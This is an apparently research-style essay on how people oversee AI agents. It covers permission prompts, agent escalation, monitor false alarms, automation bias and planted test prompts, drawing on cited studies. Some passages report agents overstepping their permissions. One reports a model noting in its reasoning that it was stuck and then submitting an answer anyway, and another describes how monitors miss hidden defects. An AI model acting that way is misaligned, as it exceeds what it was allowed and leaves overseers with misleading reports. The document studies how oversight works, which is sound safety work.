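Another way is to let low-risk actions through and review only the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review, and can also edit files inside the project, where version control keeps earlier copies. Other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to an automated reviewer. Designers could use a similar division to decide which actions a person should approve and which of those need added friction. Irreversible actions are the best candidates for friction because undo cannot reduce L.

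To do this, software has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the language model that labelled an agent's tools also had to enforce a ban on a category of action, such as deleting. It failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools it missed to 11%, but raised the share of other tools it wrongly blocked to 7%.

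When a system fails to add friction to a risky action, the mistake is more dangerous if the overseer has learned to rely on that friction. Someone used to typing a folder's name before a permanent deletion may assume that a deletion with a plain "yes" button can be undone. This assumption becomes more natural the more reliably the system adds friction where it should.

### Do fewer prompts bring closer reading?

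There is only weak evidence that overseers read ten prompts more carefully than a hundred, though the idea is plausible. Refusals fall over a session, which fits the idea but could have other explanations. The permission-policy study allows a more direct comparison, between people who had to approve every action and people who saw fewer prompts because a model screened some out. Both groups saw the same seven overstepping actions.

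| | Asked about everything | Asked only when the model was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that overstepped | 39% | 70% |
| Overstepping actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |
| Average time spent on all decisions | 142 s | 120 s |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s |

People with fewer prompts did not refuse more of the overstepping actions. They approved slightly more, though a difference this small could easily be chance. They did spend about 50% longer on each prompt, but that may not mean they read more closely. The model had removed eight of the easier decisions, and the group with more prompts may also have spent longer on the ten that remained.

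They also had more reason to be suspicious. Seven of their ten prompts concerned an action that overstepped, so an overseer who knew this should have needed less evidence to refuse. But nobody told them the proportion, and a prompt looks much the same whether or not the agent has already filtered out the safe actions. A designer who cuts the number of prompts might therefore have to tell users to be more suspicious of the remaining ones.

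The study was not designed to isolate the effect of the number of prompts, and 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to wear people down. Anthropic's testers refused least often after 50 or more prompts. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the same dangerous command after either a few or many harmless prompts, and would also record how often they refused the harmless ones.

Fewer prompts can still be an improvement, even if people read no more closely. The group with fewer prompts spent 22 seconds less on its decisions than the group that had to approve everything, and it completed 96.9% of the actions the task required, compared with 94.1%.

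## Does it help when the agent itself stops and asks?

With escalation, the agent or a monitor attached to it selects which actions to stop and ask a person about. Asking about ten actions instead of eighteen saves the overseer time, but this only helps if they are the right ten. The overseer no longer has to notice the problem herself, and most of the failures in *Looks Fine to Me* began when an overseer didn't notice one. She still has to judge what she is shown, and she gets no help with problems that never trigger a question.

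### What makes an agent stop

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to her cart, and three flavours cost the same. The agent can't finish without making a choice that she may care about. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stops at this point, and also when the request leaves something out, such as the date of a flight. A request can also contradict itself. In one example from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), the user wants statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

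An agent can also stop when its confidence is low. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent can decline to act by declaring that it lacks evidence or authority, or that policies conflict. This doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

A rule that the agent must stop before any irreversible step applies even when the agent has no doubts. It might also produce few questions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through the company's public API appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight questions per 1,000 actions. A model classified the actions without seeing their full context, so the true share could be higher.

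Repeated failure is easier for software to detect. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the screen before and after each of the agent's steps, and pauses the agent after more than eight failed steps in a row. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out mathematically whether an agent that lacks a fact should search again or ask a busy overseer it shares with other agents. Once the agent has nothing else to work on, the number of failed searches determines the choice. If it has other work, it may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can carry on while it waits. But agents that ask sooner take up more of the overseer's attention.

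A monitor's alert can help when the agent detects no problem itself. Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on programs that each contained five hidden changes. Every change altered the documented behaviour but passed the existing tests, much like the silent defects that people missed in *Looks Fine to Me*. None of the models scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these programs.

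A late escalation may help much less than an early one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an algorithm could hand a chat from an AI agent to a human worker. Chats handed over because the agent had reached its technical limits took 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled throughout, but customers rated them about the same. Chats handed over after the customer's mood had worsened took 40.8% longer, and the workers were much less able to restore the quality of service. Angry customers may be harder to satisfy whenever the handover comes, so timing might not explain the whole difference.

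### Agents ask often, but at the right moments?

Anthropic's study, from February 2026, shows how often people and agents stop the work in ordinary use. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

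Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but some of the rise from 5% to 9% may be interruptions replacing refusals. A user in manual mode can stop an action by refusing a prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

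Claude Code also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can tell to some extent when it is uncertain, although asking at random moments, but more often on harder tasks, would produce the same pattern. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it stops.

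The agent's reasons for stopping also limit what researchers can conclude about safety from these figures. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to request approval before an action in only 11%. To judge whether the agent stopped at the right times, researchers would need to know whether each answer changed what it did next, and how many mistakes it would have prevented by asking at other times.

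### Hiding information to see whether agents ask

To make those measurements, Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and added three to five gaps to each, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions. One task was to count the "quick" pit stops in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about one of the gaps. To pass a task, the agent had to resolve every gap.

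The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap | Tasks solved by asking | Tasks solved with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
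| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 90.7% |

An agent that finds most gaps will still fail most tasks if each task has several. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four only 14% of the time. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Success rates fell from 67–85% with full information to 1–9%.

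Asking everything at the start would not solve this, because most of the gaps only became apparent once the agent had begun to work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the description alone.

Noticing a gap did not always make the agent stop, either. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. An overseer who has doubts but clicks "yes" similarly fails to act on them.

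Agents can learn to ask better. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A further reward at the end depended on the share of gaps found. Leaving that aside, a question with probability p of hitting a gap is worth asking when

0.3p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 25%.

The model learned to find more gaps with fewer wasted questions, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions on database tasks. The researchers chose the 25% threshold themselves, so an agent trained this way will ask too often for an overseer whose time is valuable and too rarely for one whose data is irreplaceable.

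These models date from early 2026, and newer ones ask good questions when told to. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 100 jobs based on real software commissions and told them to clarify the client's incomplete request before starting. They also ran two of the models without any contact with the client. One, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 6% of the jobs without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. The best of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking. It is harder to build an agent that recognizes when to ask without being told. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide often miss necessary questions, while a method that looks for disagreement between several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones.

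All these tests concern information the agent needs to do the job properly. None measures whether it stops before doing something harmful, when it should ask even if it has everything it needs to succeed.

### Choices the user does not know about

An agent's questions should help most when the overseer has no other way to learn that there is a decision to make. In a week-long field study by Peng and colleagues, four blind or low-vision people gave an ordinary web agent 576 feasible tasks. In 182 of them (32%), the request was ambiguous and the agent finished the task without asking. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such cases the participants had not realised there was more than one option. A stop button would not have helped them in those cases, because they saw no reason to press it.

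Morae checks for ambiguity at every step. It writes questions about the request and the current page, answers them, and pauses if it finds a choice that matters and it has enough details to present the options. Peng and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks. Half of the tasks needed a pause, and success on those meant pausing at the right step.

| | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall |
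|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

Morae paused at 69.8% of the moments when it should have, and 59.7% of its pauses were correct. It did better than Operator when the user had a decision to make and worse when there was none. On these figures, Morae succeeds more often overall only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 32% did, and at that rate Operator would have succeeded slightly more often, by 54% to 51%. This comparison treats a needless pause and a missed choice as equally bad, though a missed choice that leaves the user with the wrong flight is probably worse for her.

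Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried both agents. With Morae, they completed an average of 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0 compared with 3.0). They also took longer, at 129 seconds per task instead of 87. Besides pausing, Morae marked its actions with sounds and had controls designed for screen readers, so the pauses may not explain all of the improvement. One participant wanted to choose how often it paused, since some people are more comfortable than others letting an agent continue.

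### Predicting when people will step in

An agent could try to learn those preferences by watching when its user intervenes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset collected for this purpose. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. They could pause the agent or take over at any step. They intervened to correct errors, add preferences they had not thought to mention, and get the agent past difficult parts of a website.

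The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by style. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and traded control back and forth with the agent. Collaborative users made short corrections earlier and then handed control back.

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the person would intervene. The best model was right about 85.3% of 251 test steps. Always predicting "no intervention" would have been just as accurate, because people left the agent alone at 85.3% of the steps. Unlike that rule, the model correctly predicted some interventions. On a measure that combines the share of interventions predicted with the share of predicted interventions that happened, it scored 0.302 out of 1, compared with 0.257 for always predicting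 an intervention. The paper reports a 61-point improvement in accuracy over the same model before training, which was right about only 24% of steps.

The researchers then built the predictions into a web agent so that it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated it an average of 36.8% higher than earlier participants had rated the original agent, on questions such as whether it matched their preferences and saved them time. Only four of the sixteen had used the original agent. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to an agent, and the ratings don't measure whether people stopped the right actions.

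There is also a deeper problem with using these predictions for safety. They concern when people *do* intervene, and an overseer needs the agent to ask when she *should*. Suppose a model learned to predict perfectly what Anthropic's testers would do. It would ask about the 13.6% of dangerous commands that they refused and stay silent about the rest. For a hands-off user, it would learn never to ask at all. (Guo and colleagues left this group out of the training data because its members had no interventions to predict.)

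Actions that people later wished they had stopped would be better training data. Sun and colleagues took a step toward this by using real sessions in which the user objected afterward. But a monitor trained on such data could learn only from mistakes that someone eventually noticed.

### When most escalations are needless

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of acceptable ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, 1,000 actions include 10 harmful and 990 acceptable. The monitor escalates 9 of the harmful actions and about 50 of the acceptable ones, so only 9 of its 59 escalations (15%) are justified. The remaining harmful action goes ahead without being escalated.

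In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, h the share of those that the monitor detects and f its false alarm rate, the share of escalations that are justified is

bh ÷ [bh + (1 − b)f].

The table shows how this changes.

| Harmful actions | Detected | False alarm rate | Escalations per 1,000 actions | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 59 | 17% |
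| 1% | 90% | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 135 | 67% |

Near-perfect detection barely changes the share of escalations that are justified, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% triples it. If agents get safer while their monitors stay the same, a shrinking share of the questions will be worth reading.

Escalation can help even when only a small share of escalated actions are harmful. If stopping an action costs $5 and a harmful action would lose $1,000, an overseer should refuse anything with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, so she should clearly refuse an escalated action with a 15% chance. If a harmful action would lose only $20, the threshold would be 25%, and she should let the same action through unless she can quickly find better evidence.

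The monitor removes 94% of the prompts that asking about all 1,000 actions would produce, but it misses one of the ten harmful actions. If the overseer always refused 13.6% of the harmful actions she was asked about, she would stop 1.4 of the ten when asked about every action and 1.2 when asked only about those the monitor escalates. To make up for the one it misses, she would have to refuse 15.1% of the harmful actions she sees. That would be only a slight improvement in her refusal rate, but the experiment on permission rules found no sign of one.

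### Acting on an alarm, and relaxing without one

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, by the psychologist Joachim Meyer, distinguishes two ways an alarm can affect an overseer. Compliance means acting on the alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when it is silent. The overseer of an AI agent complies when she treats an escalated action as suspect, and she relies on the system when she stops checking the actions it lets through.

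Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alarms are justified, and reliance on how often silence is. In the first row of the table, 15% of alarms are justified. One of the roughly 941 actions without an escalation is harmful, so silence reduces the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.1%. An overseer would then be right to treat alarms with some scepticism and to be quite confident that an action is safe when the agent doesn't escalate it.

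People don't separate the two this neatly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. The gauge was hard to read, and half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

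The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the group using it had no reason to check the gauge while it was silent. Yet even before any alarm sounded, they steered worse than the group with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. The false alarms had made them distrust silence as well. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a sensitivity of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the group whose alarm missed most failures and 3.03 for students with no alarm.

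More than half of those alarms were real (40 of 72), a much higher share than 9 of 59. The groups had only about eight students each, and a gauge reading is much simpler than an agent's command, so the effects may not be the same size for people overseeing agents. But the result suggests that a monitor with many false alarms could be worse for an overseer than no monitor.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) later found the same imbalance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which varied how trustworthy alarms and silence were. People's response to an alarm depended only on how reliable alarms had been, but their response to silence depended on the reliability of both, even though false alarms were irrelevant to whether silence could be trusted. Participants' ratings of their own confidence did not show this interference, so asking overseers how much they trust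 a monitor could miss the effect.

Not everyone learns to ignore a bad alarm, either. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students adjusted only partly to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. These were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. So if an agent's needless questions appear in the middle of the overseer's work, the overseer might keep refusing actions that should be approved.

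### Do people watch less when the agent asks?

The main danger of an agent that usually asks at the right time is that the overseer comes to rely on it to ask. She may assume that nothing is wrong when it doesn't ask, as Skitka's students apparently did when their aid failed to announce an event. The more often the agent has asked good questions, the more reasonable this assumption becomes, and the less likely she is to notice when it should have asked but didn't.

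*Sidekick* gives some evidence from a study in which thirty participants did arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two errors in each column. With Sidekick, a small window stayed green while the agent made progress, and turned yellow, orange and then red as failed steps accumulated. The agent paused at red. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, they also got a spoken and visual summary of what the agent had done.

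| | Errors in the spreadsheet | Visits to check on the agent | Time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 s |
| Small window with text and an unchanging colour | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 s |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 s |

Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with the chat window. The differences in the number and length of visits were not statistically reliable, so Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick did not require more attention. But people may have spent less time checking when they used Sidekick. Multiplying the average number of visits by their average length gives about 170 seconds of checking per eight-minute session with the chat window and 108 with Sidekick. If that difference is real, people checked for about a third less time and still left fewer errors, perhaps because they looked at better moments.

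It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the signals. The window changed colour only after more than three failed steps in a row, and two wrong scores might not trigger that. Most participants praised the colours, but much of the benefit may have come from the summaries. One participant said that the window with the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", although it carried no information about errors, so such a window may lead some people to rely on the agent when they shouldn't.

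Whether less watching matters depends on how much the agent misses. Let h be the share of harmful actions that trigger an escalation. Suppose the overseer stops a share a of the escalated actions that are harmful and a share u of the harmful ones that arrive without a warning, and would stop a share w if the agent never escalated anything. Escalation then prevents more harm when

ha + (1 − h)u > w.

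Suppose an overseer would stop 30% of harmful actions by watching alone, and stops 80% of those that the agent escalates. If the agent escalates 90% of harmful actions, she stops at least 72% of them even if she ignores everything else. If it escalates only 25%, she has to stop about 13% of the rest just to match what she would stop by watching alone. If she relaxes so much that she stops fewer than that, she does worse than with an agent that never asks. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, models asked about between 14% and 61% of the gaps. If agents are no better at recognising harm, their overseers can't safely relax very much.

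To test whether escalation makes people watch less, researchers could randomly assign overseers to one of three agents. The first would escalate when it detected a problem, the second would never escalate, and the third would ask as many questions as the first but at random moments. All three would propose the same harmful actions, made safe behind the scenes as in Anthropic's experiment, and some of these actions would trigger no escalation in any group. The share of these unannounced actions that overseers stopped would give u for the first group, and researchers could compare it with the share in the second. The third group would show whether any difference came from useful warnings or just from frequent contact with the agent. Researchers would also need to count refusals of acceptable actions. The study would need to run for weeks because overseers need time to learn that the agent usually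 asks.

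## Do practice, planted test cases and protection from blame make overseers readier to stop?

An overseer who approves one harmless command after another learns to expect that the next will probably be harmless too. That expectation is usually right, but it makes her worse at catching the exception. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images somewhat like airport security X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

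Detection rates can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, each kind of harm will be even less common.

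Part of the effect may be sensible. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. This means they demand stronger evidence before reporting a threat, as an overseer should when harm is rare. But a student looking for a picture of a gun loses nothing by missing it, so these experiments can't show whether people with real losses at stake would demand too much evidence.

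### Seeing the threat and answering too fast

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". They asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed by people who could not correct answers | Missed by people who could, before corrections | Missed after corrections |
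|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people corrected well over half of their misses. About 94% of all corrections fixed a missed tool, so people were not changing their answers at random.

An approval prompt could offer the same chance. After the overseer clicked "yes", the software could hold the command for a few seconds while she moved on to other work, and she could press a key to withdraw her approval. This would help an overseer who noticed the word "delete" just as she clicked, but not one who never read the command.

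Harder searches seem to produce more misses that people can't correct. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect when targets were difficult to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people and attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Checking a long shell command is probably more like a hard search than like looking for a picture of a hammer.

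Tiredness may matter less than people expect. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners inspected simulated baggage for an hour, and their performance did not decline whether or not they took breaks, though breaks reduced their distress. Regular breaks might therefore make an overseer's job more bearable without helping her catch more problems.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports try to counter the effect by making screeners see threats more often. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, she immediately learns whether it was fictitious. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), 1% to 4% of bags usually have a planted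 threat. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of these must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The TSA, which screens air passengers in the US, describes planted threat images as a way to keep officers "focused and attentive" on its page *Threat Image Projection*, but this is the agency's account of its own programme. Buser and colleagues analysed data from 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

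So planted threats can be used to identify which screeners are good at finding real ones. The data don't show that planting threats makes anyone better, because there was no comparison group working without them. The data also don't show how often screeners raised false alarms, because the system did not distinguish a mistaken alarm from a bag stopped for another reason, such as too much liquid.

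In laboratory experiments, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. False alarms also rose, and Chen and Howe report that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Bursts also improved sensitivity in two later studies, one of newly trained baggage screeners and one of people who examine cells for cancer.

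Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task, as airports do. Students looked for the letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays, with feedback after each planted T, improved detection of the real Ts. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting targets raised the share of real targets people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not rise noticeably in either experiment.

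However, the improvement was limited to the kind of target that was planted. When people had to look for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more of the display.

Chen and Howe had less success with a task modelled on breast screening, where real targets appeared in 4% of images. They compared two searchers who checked the same images with one searcher who checked each image once but also saw many planted targets. The total work was about the same. When the targets were blurred discs that were easy to confuse with the background, planting raised the hit rate but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Searchers got no better at telling targets from the background, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 or 14 people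 did the main search in each arrangement, but the contrast with Becker's results makes sense. Expecting more threats helps when a threat is recognisable once you look at it, but otherwise it mostly makes you more suspicious of everything.

### Planted prompts for AI agents

A coding agent could use the same method. The software would occasionally replace a routine approval prompt with one for a dangerous command, which it would block whatever the overseer answered. It would then tell her that this had been a test and show her the original prompt. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers already used most of these steps, but it planted only one command per tester to measure refusals. It therefore can't show whether repeated planting with feedback would make refusals more common.

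Planted prompts would also change what the overseer has at stake. After refusing a real prompt, she usually doesn't know whether she prevented anything, but after refusing a planted one she learns that she was right. If somebody reviews her score, approving a dangerous command counts against her even when the loss would have fallen on a customer.

How many to plant depends on how reluctant she is. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reluctant overseer with the 25% threshold waits for evidence 333 times as likely to accompany a harmful action as an acceptable one. If planting led her to expect harm in 3% of prompts, the required strength would fall to

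(0.97 ÷ 0.03) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 11,

which is close to the ideal figure of about 5. But an overseer who already used the right threshold of 0.5% would overshoot. She would start refusing actions unless the evidence was more than six times as likely to accompany an acceptable action as a harmful one. Planting would cure the first overseer's reluctance and give the second a lot of needless refusals.

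The experiments suggest that planted tests would work best for commands that look dangerous to anyone who reads them, such as one that deletes a home folder. The tests would help less with `cargo build` when a component has been tampered with, because the planted prompt would look exactly like a safe one. If Becker's result carries over, an overseer who had seen only planted deletions might get no better at spotting a leaked password, so the tests would have to cover many kinds of harm.

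Planted test cases would also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, an overseer whose agent is changing the colour of a button would probably guess that a request to delete a database was a test. A realistic version of the supplier-invoice case, where an agent sends raw rows instead of totals, would need a false history as well as a false request.

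Buser and colleagues also warn that if nearly every threat screeners see is fictitious, they may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. An overseer could make the same mistake after refusing a command and learning that it was not a test. The software should treat that refusal as real and never prompt the overseer to reconsider.

Scoring individual overseers could take months. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted threats per screener for a score good enough to compare groups, and on average more than 200 for one that could fairly affect a screener's job. If 3% of an overseer's prompts were planted, 100 tests would take about 3,300 prompts, or roughly three months at 50 prompts per working day.

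### Practising on failures

Training can let people experience an automated system's mistakes before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced cases where the aid missed a fault, while others only heard that it might fail.

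People who had seen the alarm miss faults relied on it less and overlooked fewer faults when it stayed silent, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Like Becker's students, they had learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had seen. Similarly, a developer who has practised on an agent that fails to ask permission may still believe its false account of what a command does.

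*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as much as novices. Training can still reduce the bias without preventing it, and Skitka's lessons on automation bias did reduce one kind of error. The benefit of practice may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people seemed to relax after a single correct task, which is a reason to prefer occasional planted cases to one training day.

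### Answering for mistakes, and permission to stop

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. This may look like an argument against protecting overseers from blame, but the two policies work on different parts of the decision. Accountability for accuracy makes an overseer feel more of the loss from a harmful action. Protection from blame makes a needless stop less embarrassing. For the reluctant overseer, who counts $20 of embarrassment and only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for stopping would be:

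| Policy | Chance of harm at which she stops |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
| No embarrassment for stopping | 5% |
| Feels the whole loss | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.5% |

Protection from blame alone would leave this overseer ten times too reluctant to intervene. Evidence from aviation offers some support for this. Under a no-fault go-around policy, an airline promises not to punish crews for abandoning a landing. Hardly any pilots surveyed by Blajev and Curtis reported being reprimanded for abandoning one, yet crews continued nearly all unstable approaches. The survey did not compare airlines with and without such a policy, so the promise may still help somewhat.

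On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time. Pulling the cord is much less disruptive than stopping the line, so a worker can do it on a mere suspicion. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a button that holds one action and calls a colleague to review it while the agent continues with other work. Toyota's reputation for quality doesn't show how much the cord itself helps, though, because the company combines it with training, team leaders and many other practices.

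Stop-work rules in hazardous industries let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe, without penalty. A company can easily count these stops, but the count is hard to interpret. A high count could reflect good judgement, a dangerous site or needless caution, and a low one could reflect safe work or workers who are afraid to halt a job.

Formal permission also doesn't remove the discomfort of harming someone by intervening. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Nobody threatened to punish them, but one participant who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away, because the student would otherwise have kept them. Another participant in the same group looked for students whom the AI might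 have failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more. Overseers may therefore be readier to correct an error when the correction helps someone than when it takes something away.

Most of the graders began by marking every answer again, which they found slow and frustrating. In four workshops, they asked for a clear description of their responsibilities, more information about where the AI was weak, work that felt meaningful, and contact with other people. They wanted to sort the answers so they could start with borderline cases or those where the AI was least confident.

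Some of what they wanted would not make them better overseers. Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting each mark, to discourage people from regrading everything. This saves effort, but it makes an answer that nobody read look the same as one that somebody checked. Three groups wanted to treat the AI as a colleague who could share responsibility, which might make them feel the loss less when it was wrong. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught, so these are accounts of what overseers prefer. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where graders could share strange answers. Overseers of AI agents could collect strange commands in the same way and use them as realistic planted tests.

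### Would a second overseer help?

Anthropic's average tester refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two such people checked every command and either could block it, they would stop about 25% of the dangerous ones, provided their mistakes were independent. They would also need twice the working time and refuse nearly twice as many acceptable commands.

Two overseers' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on pairs of searchers as mixed, and Chen and Howe, citing Wolfe's work, report that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Anthropic's figures show a similar overlap between people and software. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

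A second person can also make the first less careful, because people tend to put in less effort when others share the job, which is called social loafing. If each overseer's refusal rate fell from 13.6% to 7% because each expected the other to check, the pair would stop no more dangerous commands than one person working alone. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, though the experiment doesn't show whether loafing was the reason.

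Giving the two overseers different jobs might avoid some of this. In the invoice example, one could compare the agent's request with the user's instructions while the other checked the contents of the attachment. Neither could then assume that the other had already done her job for her, and the overseer whose only task was to check the file would have the raw rows in front of her.

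## When should the decision to stop be taken away from the overseer?

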